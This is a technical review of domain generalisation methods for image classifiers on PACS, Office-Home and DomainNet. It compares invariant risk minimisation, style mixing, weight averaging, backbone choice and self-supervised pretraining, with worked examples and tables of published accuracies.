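Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no algorithm they tested beat ordinary training (ERM) by more than a point on average across seven datasets. A specialised method could still do better on PACS and Office-Home, but most don't. The clearest exceptions are methods that average a network's weights, which gain roughly one to four points depending on the baseline. Changing the backbone has sometimes raised scores by far more.

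### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) aims to learn features for which the same linear classifier is optimal in every source domain. If sketches are held out, IRM assumes that features that work equally well on photographs, paintings and cartoons, such as an animal's outline, will also work on sketches. It discourages reliance on features that are more reliable in some source domains than in others.

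Finding the best classifier for each domain at every training step would take too long, so IRM's inventors used a shortcut. Let $L_i(w,\Theta)$ be the average loss in source domain $i$ after multiplying all the network's scores by a number $w$. Training minimises

$$\frac1S\sum_{i=1}^{S}\left[L_i(1,\Theta)+\beta\left(\frac{\partial L_i(w,\Theta)}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right],$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The slope is zero if the scores already have the right size for that domain. If larger scores would reduce the loss on photographs and smaller ones would reduce it on cartoons, no single classifier is best for both, and the penalty is positive.

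In Colored MNIST, colour matches the label 90% of the time in one source domain and 80% in the other, so a classifier that uses only colour should be 90% confident in the first and 80% confident in the second. Ordinary training on both domains gives it 85% confidence in each, so its slopes are about −0.087 and +0.087. A classifier that uses only shape is right 75% of the time in both domains, so its slopes are zero. But the colour classifier has the lower ordinary loss, 0.42 against 0.56, so the shape classifier has the lower total loss only if the penalty weight $\beta$ is above about 19. IRM's success therefore depends heavily on the researcher's choice of $\beta$.

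PACS is much less suited to IRM. Fur texture may be about equally informative in photographs and paintings, and no penalty computed on these source domains can detect that sketches lack it. Class proportions also differ between domains. The best classifier for an ambiguous image leans towards the classes that are common in its domain, so even good shape features may not satisfy IRM's condition exactly. Finally, a large network can classify nearly all its training images correctly and with high confidence. The loss and its slope are then close to zero in every domain, whichever features the network relies on.

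With a ResNet-50 and training-domain validation, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that invariant risk minimisation (IRM) reached 84.4 ± 1.1% accuracy on PACS and 66.6 ± 1.0% on Office-Home, against 85.7 ± 0.5% and 67.5 ± 0.5% for ordinary training (ERM). Neither difference is much larger than the noise. In *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization*, Lu and Wang (2025) ran a similar comparison after deliberately mislabelling a quarter of the training images. IRM was level with ERM on PACS (77.1% against 76.7%) but three points behind on Office-Home (57.6% against 60.7%), where it was worse in all four domains.

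IRM also needs at least two source domains to compare, and CORAL needs at least two to align with one another. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2025) reports single-source results in which CORAL has exactly the same accuracies as plain training with each of two standard optimisers. The ERM and CORAL rows in Xu and colleagues' single-source table are also identical, probably for the same reason rather than because of a copying error.

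### Mixing styles

MixStyle, a method from 2021, targets style shift more directly. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 turns an image into a stack of channels, each of which maps how strongly some pattern appears at each location. In the early layers, the mean and spread of a channel largely reflect colour, contrast and texture. MixStyle replaces them with a blend of the values from two images. If a channel has values $z$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in the first image, and $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde\sigma$ in the second, the new values are

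$$z'=\big(\alpha\sigma+(1-\alpha)\tilde\sigma\big)\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\alpha\mu+(1-\alpha)\tilde\mu,$$

where $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose the channel has mean 4 and standard deviation 2 in a photograph of a horse, and mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 in a cartoon. With $\alpha=0.6$, the new mean is 2.8 and the new standard deviation 1.4, so a location with the value 6 now has 4.2. It is still one standard deviation above the mean, so the spatial pattern survives. The label remains "horse".

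A related technique alters the image itself. A Fourier transform splits a picture into waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). Replacing a photograph's amplitudes with those of a painting, while keeping the photograph's phases, changes its colours and contrast but leaves its outlines mostly recognisable.

Both techniques assume that these simple statistics capture style and that spatial arrangement determines the class. This is plausible for photographs and paintings. It is less plausible for sketches, because changing a channel's average strength cannot reduce a shaded horse to an outline. It also cannot give the horse a cartoon's proportions. Blending photographs, paintings and cartoons produces only styles between those three, and sketches may lie outside that range. The assumption fails whenever colour or texture helps identify the object.

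Kritikos and colleagues list MixStyle with a ResNet-50 at 85.2% on PACS, about the same as ERM, but at 60.4% on Office-Home, six points below ERM's 66.5%. Compared with the ERM accuracies from the 2020 DomainBed study, MixStyle is level on Clipart and 8 to 12 points behind on the other three Office-Home domains. Colour and texture may matter more for telling apart Office-Home's 65 kinds of object than PACS's seven. But the two sets of runs weren't matched, and badly chosen settings could also explain the drop.

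Ordinary training (ERM) is a stronger baseline than its name suggests. DomainBed's version already shifts the colours of training images at random and turns 10% of them grey. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe such augmentation as "feature removal", because the network learns to ignore features that the changes make unreliable. SagNet, which also discourages reliance on texture, does somewhat better than MixStyle, with 86.3% on PACS and 68.1% on Office-Home.

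### Averaging weights

Weight averaging leaves the training loss alone. *SelfReg* (2021) gives the general formula. If $\theta_t$ is the network's weights after step $t$, the researcher starts saving them at step $m$, saves them again every $c$ steps, and uses the mean:

$$\bar\theta=\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\theta_{m+ic}.$$

SWAD, the best-known version of weight averaging for domain generalisation, averages the network's weights from every training step ($c=1$) and uses the loss on source validation images to decide when to start and stop averaging. This produces a single network that classifies images as quickly as one trained the ordinary way.

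The averaged network behaves much like a committee of the networks that went into it. Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *High-Rate Mixout*, give the argument for a closely related method. Let $\Delta_k=\theta_k-\bar\theta$ be the difference between network $k$ and the average. For small differences,

$$f(x;\theta_k)\approx f(x;\bar\theta)+\nabla f(x;\bar\theta)^{\top}\Delta_k .$$

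The differences add up to zero, so averaging this over all $K$ networks leaves

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(x;\theta_k)\approx f(x;\bar\theta).$$

Averaging the predictions of several networks helps when the networks make different mistakes. If one network scores a sketched horse highest as "dog" and another as "giraffe", the average may still be highest for "horse". Averaging the networks' weights approximates this, but the approximation breaks down if the weights are far apart, so it helps that the networks all started from the same pretrained backbone.

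The other common explanation is that averaging finds a flat minimum, a region where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. A change of style might then reduce accuracy less too. *SelfReg* treats it as known that flatter minima guarantee better generalisation, but that claim is too strong. SAM, an optimiser that seeks flat regions directly, scores 85.3% on PACS and 68.0% on Office-Home in a table from Cho and colleagues, only 1.1 and 0.4 points above the standard optimiser Adam. SWAD's gains are larger, so flatness probably isn't the whole explanation.

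Weight averaging needs no domain labels or specific assumptions about how sketches differ from photographs. However, it relies on the networks' mistakes on a new style partly cancelling out. If all the networks recognise dogs by their fur, the averaged network will also do so.

These are published ResNet-50 results, as Kritikos and colleagues and Cho and colleagues list them:

| Method | PACS | Office-Home |
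| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM (2021 DomainBed run) | 85.5% | 66.5% |
| IRM | 83.5% | 64.3% |
| MixStyle | 85.2% | 60.4% |
| SagNet | 86.3% | 68.1% |
| SWAD | 88.1% | 70.6% |

SWAD beats ERM by 2.6 points on PACS and 4.1 on Office-Home. The tables don't include standard errors, but ERM's standard error was about 0.5 on each dataset in the 2020 study, so these gains are unlikely to be due to chance. On PACS, the improvement is 4.6 points on paintings, 3.2 on sketches, 2.6 on cartoons and 0.1 on photographs, where there was little room to improve.

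### How the baseline changes the gain

A method's gain also depends on how well the researchers trained the baseline. GENIE, the optimiser that Cho and colleagues propose, rescales the updates so that no small group of weights dominates training. In their main comparison, it scores 87.8% on PACS and 69.7% on Office-Home, against 84.2% and 67.6% for Adam. They took the Adam figures from another paper that used the same protocol.

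In a second comparison on Office-Home, Adam scores 63.6% and GENIE 70.0%. GENIE's lead grows from 2.1 points to 6.4, mainly because Adam scores four points lower than in the first comparison. SGD, another standard optimiser, falls from 68.5% to 51.3% between the two. On PACS, doubling the number of training steps reduced GENIE's lead from 4.2 points to 1.0, as Adam rose from 84.2% to 86.1% and GENIE fell from 88.4% to 87.1%.

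A baseline can also be unusually strong. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues measured plain ERM with a ResNet-50 at 87.7% on PACS and 70.5% on Office-Home, almost the same as SWAD's published scores. DomainBed's ERM baseline uses the same algorithm and type of network, so the higher scores here must come from the training recipe or from different pretrained ImageNet weights. Comparing SWAD's published scores with this baseline would make its weight averaging look ineffective.

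### Comparisons within one set-up

A fairer test runs every method under the same conditions. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues did this with two backbones of similar size, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-S/16. These are their accuracies, with standard errors over three runs where they give them:

| Method | PACS, ResNet-50 | Office-Home, ResNet-50 | PACS, ViT-S/16 | Office-Home, ViT-S/16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
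| ERM | 87.66 ± 0.71 | 70.46 ± 0.70 | 86.04 ± 0.68 | 71.14 ± 0.38 |
| CORAL | 87.40 ± 0.67 | 71.23 ± 0.34 | – | – |
| High-rate Mixout | 87.94 ± 0.87 | 72.14 ± 0.30 | 86.79 ± 0.52 | 72.58 ± 0.18 |
| Average of 18 networks' weights | 89.21 | 71.74 | 88.38 | 72.95 |
| Average of 18 networks' predictions | 89.05 | 71.77 | 87.89 | 72.99 |

The 18-network weight average beats ERM in all four columns, by between 1.3 and 2.3 points. It also scores within half a point of averaging the networks' predictions, as expected if the committee explanation is right. Each average requires 18 training runs, but the networks came from the search for good settings, so a researcher who runs such a search will already have trained most of them.

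SWAD averages weights within a single training run. The closest method to it here is one that Aminbeidokhti and colleagues tested on Office-Home. That method raised accuracy from ERM's 70.5% to 71.6% with ResNet-50 and from 71.1% to 71.9% with ViT-S/16. Each gain is 1.5 to 2 times ERM's standard error. Averaging within a run probably helps, but the gain is closer to one percentage point than to the four that SWAD's published score suggests.

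High-rate Mixout, the method the paper proposes, also needs only one training run. At each training step it temporarily resets most of the weights to their pretrained values (80% of the filters in ResNet-50 and 90% of the weights in most layers of ViT-S/16). This discourages the network from drifting far from what it learned in pretraining. The improvement on Office-Home is fairly convincing, at 1.7 points with ResNet-50 and 1.4 with ViT-S/16, but on PACS it is smaller than the noise.

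With ViT-S/16 on Office-Home, Mixout reached about the same accuracy on the source styles as dropout, a standard technique that switches off neurons at random during training. Mixout was clearly better only on the held-out style, so it doesn't seem to work simply by making a better classifier in general.

Lu and Wang's experiment with mislabelled images tested parts of ERM++, a package of improvements to ordinary training (ERM). ERM++ scored 82.4% on PACS and 66.3% on Office-Home, more than five points above ERM on both. It also beat all six specialised methods tested alongside it, the best of which were ADRMX on PACS (80.1%) and CORAL on Office-Home (63.0%). Lu and Wang's own method, built on ERM++, added another 1.3 points on PACS and 1.2 on Office-Home. The noisy labels make these scores lower than usual, and they may exaggerate the benefit of careful training, since a network that trains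 badly has more wrong labels to memorise. The full ERM++ package also includes weight averaging, which may account for part of its advantage.

### How much comes from the backbone?

Li and colleagues' 2017 low-rank method scored 69.2% on PACS with an AlexNet, 2.2 points above ordinary fine-tuning of the same network. In 2020, ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM) with a ResNet-50 reached 85.7%, which was 18.6 points above the AlexNet baseline and 1.2 points above the best previously published result.

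Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that the larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning all contributed to the 18.6-point difference, but they didn't measure them separately. Their study does show that an algorithm's score can depend heavily on the network and training used with it. MLDG, which practises for new domains by treating some of the source domains as test domains, scored 70.0% on PACS in the 2018 paper that introduced it and 84.8% in DomainBed. Better networks and training raised its score by almost 15 points, but it was still slightly below ERM.

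Something similar may be happening again with VMamba-T, a newer type of network also pretrained on ImageNet. Of the 17 methods that Kritikos and colleagues compare, the three that use VMamba-T score between 91.2% and 92.6% on PACS and between 75.6% and 78.5% on Office-Home. Even the lowest of these scores beat the best results from the twelve ResNet-50 methods, which are 88.8% on PACS and 71.8% on Office-Home. One of the three, Kritikos and colleagues' own CrossFlowDG, also uses CLIP's text encoder, but DGFamba, another of the three, scores higher on both datasets.

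A newer backbone doesn't always improve accuracy. The two methods in that comparison that use DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, score 86.3% and 86.7% on PACS, lower than SWAD with a ResNet-50. In Aminbeidokhti and colleagues' experiments, replacing ResNet-50 with ViT-S/16 lowered ERM's accuracy by 1.6 points on PACS but raised it by 0.7 points on Office-Home.

When both the backbone and the method change, there is no unique way to divide the gain between them. On Office-Home, going from ERM with ResNet-50 to the 18-network weight average with ViT-S/16 adds 2.49 points. If the backbone changes first, it accounts for 0.68 points and the method for 1.81 (73% of the gain). If the method changes first, it accounts for 1.28 points (51%) and the backbone for 1.21. Calculating both splits requires results for all four combinations of backbone and method, and most papers report just one or two.

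### Is benchmark progress mostly better pretraining?

One view is that domain generalisation methods mostly help by preserving good pretrained features. Accuracy on PACS rose by 25.6 points from AlexNet with ordinary fine-tuning to the best VMamba-T method. ERM with a ResNet-50 had already achieved 18.6 of those points, or nearly three quarters, without any special method for domain shift. SWAD adds another 2.4 on the same backbone. The methods that do work also tend to rely on pretraining. Mixout keeps the network close to its pretrained weights, and averaging the weights of separate runs works best when they share a pretrained starting point.

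Weight averaging still helps after the backbone changes, which is the main reply to the objection that it only makes up for the weaknesses of an old network. If that were so, we would expect it to help a newer network less. In Aminbeidokhti and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of averaging 18 networks was larger with ViT-S/16 than with ResNet-50, at 2.3 points against 1.6 on PACS and 1.8 against 1.3 on Office-Home. Given ERM's standard errors, it is safer to conclude only that the benefit did not shrink.

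This reply is sound, but the two backbones perform about equally well on these datasets, so the experiment can't show what happens with a much stronger one. Weight averaging is also a general technique for training neural networks, so its success only weakly supports methods designed specifically for domain shift, such as IRM and MixStyle.

The pretraining argument looks right for most of the period since 2017, if "pretraining" includes better networks and training recipes. It is less certain for the most recent gains. VMamba-T leads the best ResNet-50 method by 3.8 points on PACS, but Kritikos and colleagues' tables don't include VMamba-T with plain ERM, so they can't show whether the lead comes from the network or from the methods built on it. Fine-tuning VMamba-T with plain ERM, using the same rule for choosing settings, would answer most of that question.

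## Can features that cross styles be learned without labels?

Researchers have tried self-supervised learning, which needs no class labels, on the source domains, as an extra task during ordinary training and to pretrain a backbone from random weights. The resulting features carry over to new styles, but on PACS, a backbone trained only on the source images is still far less accurate than one pretrained on ImageNet.

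### Jigsaw puzzles as a second task

Carlucci, D'Innocente and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Generalization by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, added a self-supervised task to supervised training. Their method, JiGen, cuts an image into a 3 × 3 grid, shuffles the nine tiles and joins them into a new image of the original size. Nine tiles have 362,880 possible orders. Carlucci and colleagues chose 30 that differ from one another in as many positions as possible, and gave each a number. The network has one output layer that names the object and another that gives the number of the order. Training minimises

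$$L_{\text{class}}+\alpha L_{\text{jigsaw}},$$

where both losses are cross-entropies and $\alpha$ is the weight of the jigsaw task. Only intact images count towards the first loss, since shuffling would make the objects harder to recognise. At test time, the network uses only the object layer.

Putting shuffled image tiles back in order is meant to make a network learn how the parts of a horse fit together, which is much the same in a photograph and a sketch. But the network could instead match colours along the edges of the tiles. Carlucci and colleagues turned 10% of tiles grey at random, which makes that shortcut a little harder.

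The networks started from ImageNet weights and trained with all the source labels:

| Network | Art painting | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 66.7 | 69.4 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 71.5 |
| AlexNet with jigsaw | 67.6 | 71.7 | 89.0 | 65.2 | 73.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 77.9 | 74.9 | 95.7 | 67.7 | 79.1 |
| ResNet-18 with jigsaw | 79.4 | 75.3 | 96.0 | 71.4 | 80.5 |

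On PACS, the gain is 1.9 points with AlexNet and 1.5 with ResNet-18, and more than 60% of it comes from Sketch in both cases. On Office-Home, the gain is only 0.7 points. These are averages of three runs without standard errors, so the Office-Home gain may be noise.

Carlucci and colleagues measured these gains against their own baselines. The first gain would be 6.3 points against Li and colleagues' AlexNet baseline of 67.1%. Another task, recognising how far an image has been rotated (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees), added only 0.6 points to the AlexNet baseline. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that orientation is less informative in cartoons and sketches, which often show objects at odd angles.

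They also tried a network pretrained only on jigsaw puzzles made from ImageNet pictures. After fine-tuning on PACS, it averaged 59.4%, compared with 62.7% for the same architecture pretrained with labels. They conclude that ignoring the labels loses information about the objects, but the results varied by domain. The jigsaw network was 15 points worse on photographs and 12 points worse on paintings, yet 12 points better on sketches (58.0% against 45.7%).

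### The unsupervised domain generalisation protocol

JiGen needs a class label for every source image. *Towards Unsupervised Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposed a task that needs far fewer. Researchers pretrain a backbone on source images without class labels, train a classifier on a small labelled fraction of the source images, and test it on a domain that appeared in neither step. The labelled images must cover the same classes as the test images, but the unlabelled ones can show other classes.

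On PACS, Zhang and colleagues hold out one domain at a time, as usual, and use 1%, 5%, 10% or 100% of the labels. With Sketch held out, 1% is about 55 images, or about eight per class in total across the other three styles. They also use 20 of DomainNet's 345 classes and divide its six domains into two groups. They train on Painting, Real and Sketch and test on Clipart, Infograph and Quickdraw, then swap the groups. In the DomainNet experiments, 1% is fewer than 200 labelled images.

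The researchers pretrain a ResNet-18 backbone from random weights for 1,000 epochs (passes through the images). They then train a linear probe if they use 1% or 5% of the labels, or fine-tune the whole network if they use 10% or more. A jump in accuracy between 5% and 10% can therefore come from the change of procedure as well as from the extra labels.

The ERM baseline skips the pretraining, so at the two lowest fractions it is just a linear classifier on random features. At those fractions it scores 13.8% and 16.1% on PACS, where random guessing would score about 14%.

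Pretraining also helps when every source image has a label. The baseline then reaches 30.3%, while SimCLR V2, a standard self-supervised method, reaches 50.1%. Zhang and colleagues argue that source labels teach the network patterns that hold only in the source styles. A simpler explanation is that the baseline trained for just 30 epochs from random weights, while SimCLR V2 trained for 1,000 more. Carlucci and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 for 30 epochs, but started from ImageNet weights and got 79.1%.

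The advantage may disappear with better supervised training. *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025) compared supervised and unsupervised training with a ResNet-50 and found similar accuracy in most PACS domains. Accuracy was lowest on Sketch.

### How contrastive learning can learn style

SimCLR V2 is a contrastive method, which means that it matches two altered copies of each image and separates them from other images, called negatives. If $f$ is the feature vector of one copy, $v$ that of the other, and $q_1,\dots,q_K$ are those of the negatives, the usual loss is

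$$-\log\frac{\exp(v\cdot f/\tau)}{\exp(v\cdot f/\tau)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(q_k\cdot f/\tau)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The formula doesn't use class labels, so any feature that separates an image from its negatives can reduce the loss, including style.

Suppose a photographed dog is the image to match, and a photographed horse, a sketched dog and a sketched horse are possible negatives. One backbone encodes only style, so two images have similarity 1 if they share a style and 0 otherwise. A second does the same with content (dog or horse). A third encodes both equally, so images that share only one of the two have similarity 0.5. With $\tau=0.5$, similarities of 1, 0.5 and 0 contribute $e^2\approx7.39$, $e\approx2.72$ and 1 to the sum, respectively.

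With all three negatives, the style backbone separates the photographed dog from both sketches but not from the photographed horse. Its loss is

$$-\log\frac{7.39}{7.39+7.39+1+1}\approx0.82.$$

The content backbone fails on the sketched dog instead, and its loss is the same. The other cases work out as follows:

| Negatives | Style only | Content only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three other images | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
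| The two sketches | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| The photographed horse | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.31 |

If the negatives are all sketches, encoding only style gives the lowest loss. Encoding only content does badly because the sketched dog counts as a negative even though it has the same content as the original image. Even with all three negatives, a backbone that could already distinguish dogs from horses would lower its loss by encoding style too. Encoding style raises the loss only when the negative has the same style as the original image.

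The example treats style and content as equally easy to learn. PACS has seven classes and only three source styles per run, so knowing an image's class can rule out more of the negatives than knowing its style. But style is probably easier to learn, because a small patch is often enough to tell a photograph from a sketch. Harary, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Generalization by Learning a Bridge Across Domains*, say that separating domains is much easier than separating classes, and that standard self-supervised methods tend to separate domains first. Cropping and recolouring don't prevent this, since both copies of a photograph still look like photographs. *Adapting self-supervised representations to multi-domain setups* also reports poor generalisation to unseen domains, even after self-supervised training on a mixture of domains.

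Encoding style isn't always harmful. In the example, a linear probe trained on photographs could use only the content features of the backbone that encodes both style and content, and would then classify the sketches correctly. *Connect, Not Collapse* (2022) develops this idea, arguing that contrastive features can transfer when images that share only a class, or only a domain, are more closely connected than images that share neither. "Connected" means roughly that altered copies of the images are easy to confuse. On real datasets, the relative strengths of these connections predicted accuracy on the target domain. Pretraining only on the images most typical of their domain lowered that accuracy more than pretraining on a random subset, presumably because it removed the images that link the domains. However, this work concerns adaptation, where the unlabelled images include the target style.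 When Sketch is held out in Zhang and colleagues' protocol, there are no sketches to form such links.

### Comparing images within a style

Zhang and colleagues' own method, DARLING, compares each image mainly with negatives from its own domain or similar ones. A small network estimates the probability $w_{n,d}$ that image $n$ comes from domain $d$, and the loss for that image becomes

$$-\log\sum_d w_{n,d}\,\frac{\exp(v_n\cdot f_n/\tau)}{\exp(v_n\cdot f_n/\tau)+\sum_{q\in Q_d}\exp(q\cdot f_n/\tau)},$$

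where $Q_d$ holds the negatives for domain $d$. A realistic painting might get substantial weights for both paintings and photographs. The negatives are feature vectors that training adjusts to make them hard to tell from real images in their domain.

In one DomainNet experiment, the unlabelled pretraining images came from 100 classes, and the test used 20 different ones. Ordinary contrastive pretraining gave an average accuracy of 48.8%. Using separate, adjusted negatives for each domain raised this to 54.2%, and adding the similarity weights raised it to 56.9%. Adjusting the negatives probably doesn't explain the first gain by itself, because AdCo, which adjusts its negatives but doesn't separate them by domain, scored 49.2%. Zhang and colleagues also report that DARLING beat ImageNet pretraining once it had at least 100 classes to learn from, even though it used less than a tenth as many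 images.

If an image's negatives come from its own domain, encoding the domain's style doesn't help the model tell them apart, but this doesn't give photographed and sketched dogs similar features. A backbone could recognise photographed dogs by their fur and sketched dogs by their outline.

### Using edges as a bridge

BrAD, a method by Harary and colleagues, links the styles through edge-like drawings. A separate network for each source domain converts its images into drawings, and the contrastive loss matches one copy of an image with the drawing of the other copy. A photographed dog and a cartoon dog each have to match their own drawing, and the two drawings look fairly alike. BrAD also keeps separate negatives for each domain and uses a domain classifier, as DANN does, to make drawings from different domains harder to tell apart. Only the backbone remains after training, so test images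 need no conversion.

Most of BrAD's benefit seems to come from its use of edge images. Harary and colleagues tested this on DomainNet in an adaptation task with one labelled image per class and no ImageNet weights. MoCo V2, the contrastive method BrAD builds on, scored 16.8%. Adding separate negatives and the domain classifier raised this to 20.6%. Adding a standard edge detector raised it to 31.5%, and using edge networks trained along with the backbone instead raised it to 34.3%. Those networks had first been trained on some human-drawn outlines, but removing this step made little difference.

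Edge pictures look a lot like sketches, so Sketch may not be a completely new style for BrAD when it is the held-out domain. This resemblance can't be the main reason for BrAD's success, because with 1% of the labels BrAD beats DARLING by 7 points on Sketch but by 34 on Photo. The resemblance could explain more of the lead with 10% of the labels, when BrAD is ahead by 25 points on Sketch and 19 on Photo.

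### Methods that don't need separate negatives

Another way to stop style from separating images is to give all the images in a batch a similar style. *Towards Domain-Invariant Self-Supervised Learning with Batch Styles Standardization* (Scalbert, Vakalopoulou and Couzinié-Devy, 2023) does this with a method called BSS, which changes style using Fourier amplitudes and doesn't need domain labels.

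*Domain Invariant Masked Autoencoders for Self-supervised Learning from Multi-domains* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduces DiMAE, which uses no negatives. DiMAE mixes the Fourier amplitudes of other domains into an image, hides part of the result, and trains the network to reconstruct the hidden part as it appeared in the original image. Each source domain has its own decoder (the part that produces the reconstruction). The decoder can supply the style, so the backbone can mainly encode content.

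In a small DomainNet test, Yang and colleagues report 48.6% with separate decoders and 38.1% with a shared one. The shared-decoder results for two kinds of mixing, 38.09% and 37.50%, are identical to those from a different test, where the decoders were separate but the mixing also altered content. One pair may be a copying error, so these figures need some caution.

*Minimal Semantic Sufficiency Meets Unsupervised Domain Generalization* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) returns to contrastive learning with MS-UDG, which doesn't use domain labels either. It splits an image's features into content and everything else, and one loss pushes the two parts apart. Another loss requires a decoder to rebuild one copy of an image from that copy's non-content features and the other copy's content features, so the non-content features have to contain whatever differs between the copies.

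### Results by label fraction

These are average accuracies, in per cent, over the four PACS domains and the six DomainNet domains. CycleMAE is a later masked autoencoder from the same line of work as DiMAE.

| Method | Starting weights | PACS 1% | PACS 5% | PACS 10% | PACS 100% | DomainNet 1% | DomainNet 5% | DomainNet 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | Random | 13.8 | 16.1 | 15.8 | 30.3 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 9.3 |
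| MoCo V2 | Random | 21.9 | 30.6 | 32.1 | 43.0 | 12.9 | 19.8 | 23.0 |
| SimCLR V2 | Random | 25.9 | 40.7 | 41.6 | 50.1 | 16.5 | 22.5 | 25.8 |
| DARLING | Random | 26.2 | 39.2 | 42.5 | 51.2 | 16.5 | 24.8 | 27.0 |
| BrAD | Random | 43.8 | 52.0 | 55.5 | – | 27.4 | 37.8 | 41.1 |
| DiMAE | ImageNet | 34.7 | 40.9 | 58.7 | 64.4 | 21.4 | 28.3 | 51.2 |
| CycleMAE | Uncertain | 39.8 | 45.4 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 24.7 | 32.0 | 53.0 |
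| BSS with SimCLR | Uncertain | 44.9 | 56.4 | 60.0 | 70.2 | 34.8 | 42.6 | 44.4 |
| MS-UDG | ImageNet | 45.3 | 63.0 | 68.4 | 72.9 | 34.9 | 44.1 | 55.5 |

On PACS, DARLING trails SimCLR V2 with 5% of the labels and leads by about a point or less at the other label fractions, although Zhang and colleagues write that it beats the other methods at every fraction. Restricting the negatives therefore has no clear benefit on PACS, though it may on DomainNet. BrAD beats DARLING by a much more convincing 13 to 18 points on PACS, even though BrAD used a linear probe throughout and DARLING fine-tuned the whole network with 10% of the labels.

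MS-UDG has the highest average in every column, but with 1% of the labels its lead over BSS is only 0.1 points on DomainNet and 0.4 on PACS. With so few labelled images, a different random selection could easily reverse their order.

### Unequal starting weights

The comparisons that show large gains for DiMAE and MS-UDG over the older methods are not fair. Both use a small vision transformer that starts from ImageNet weights. Pan and colleagues say they initialised the self-supervised models from ImageNet to make the comparison fair, yet nearly all their figures for MoCo V2, SimCLR V2 and DARLING are identical to Zhang and colleagues' results for a ResNet-18 with random starting weights.

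With 10% of the PACS labels, Pan and colleagues' MS-UDG beats SimCLR V2 by 26.7 points. Their ablation shows that only 3.5 of those points come from its two new losses. Without them, MS-UDG is an ordinary contrastive method with Fourier style changes, and it still scores 64.8%, 23.2 points above SimCLR V2. The rest of the gain must come from some combination of ImageNet pretraining, the transformer and the style changes.

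DiMAE's results are also less impressive given its starting weights. With 1% and 5% of the labels, BrAD beats it by 9 and 11 points on PACS, apparently without using ImageNet. DiMAE overtakes BrAD only at 10%, where it switches to fine-tuning and BrAD does not. Pan and colleagues' table also understates BrAD's accuracy on DomainNet with 5% of the labels. It lists 24.7%, along with the same six accuracies it gives for CycleMAE at 1%, while Harary and colleagues reported 37.8%.

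When all the PACS labels are used, it isn't clear that self-supervised training on the source images helps a network that starts from ImageNet weights. MS-UDG reaches 72.9% with a ViT-S/16, whereas Aminbeidokhti and colleagues got 86.0% from ordinary fine-tuning of the same type of network. The ImageNet weights and training recipes may differ, so this gap doesn't prove that the self-supervised training lowered accuracy. A direct test would fine-tune the same ImageNet backbone with and without self-supervised training first.

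The evidence that a good self-supervised method adds to the benefit of ImageNet pretraining is better when labels are scarce. Harary and colleagues repeated their one-label-per-class adaptation task, starting every version from ImageNet weights. The edge pictures raised accuracy from 38.7% to 48.6% with one label per class, and from 51.1% to 58.3% with three.

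## How well do pretrained self-supervised features cross styles?

Self-supervised pretraining works much better on ImageNet than on a few thousand PACS images. A ResNet-18 pretrained with MoCo V2 on the source images alone reached 43.0% on PACS, even with all the source labels. A ResNet-50 pretrained with MoCo V2 on ImageNet reaches 84.1% after fine-tuning, about a point below one pretrained with labels. But a linear probe on the same ImageNet features reaches only 61.4%, so accuracy depends heavily on whether researchers fine-tune the network.

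### What a probe and fine-tuning each measure

A probe's score shows whether class boundaries learned from photographs, paintings and cartoons also separate the classes in sketches. Fine-tuning changes the pretrained weights, so a fine-tuned network's score shows how good a starting point those weights are.

Fine-tuning might seem certain to win when there are enough source images, since it can adjust everything a probe can and more. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain why it can lose on a new kind of image. A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose a network computes

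$$v\,(b_1x_1+b_2x_2),$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two visual clues, $b_1$ and $b_2$ belong to the backbone, and $v$ is the classifier on top. The correct output is $20x_1+20x_2$. Pretraining has set both $b_1$ and $b_2$ to 3, which is ideal, because only the scale is missing. The second clue appears only in sketches, so $x_2=0$ in every training image.

A probe learns $v=20/3$, which gives the correct output for every input, including sketches. Fine-tuning also changes $b_1$, but it can't change $b_2$, because $x_2$ is zero in every training image and so the training error doesn't depend on $b_2$. If $v$ starts at 0 and training takes very small steps, $b_1^2-v^2$ stays at 9. Training stops when $vb_1=20$, which gives $v=4$ and $b_1=5$. The network now computes $20x_1+12x_2$, which is still correct for every training image but gives 12 instead of 20 for a sketch with $x_2=1$.

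The remedy is to train a probe first and fine-tune from there. In the example, $v$ would start at 20/3, where the training error is already zero, so fine-tuning would change nothing.

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for two-layer linear networks, assuming that the training data leave some directions unexplored. As the pretrained features approach perfection, the probe's error on shifted data becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning. They also tested real networks on ten distribution shifts. On new images similar to the training images, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy and probes 82.9%. On shifted images, probes did better, averaging 66.2% against 59.3% for fine-tuning. Training a probe first and then fine-tuning did best on both, averaging 85.7% and 68.9%.

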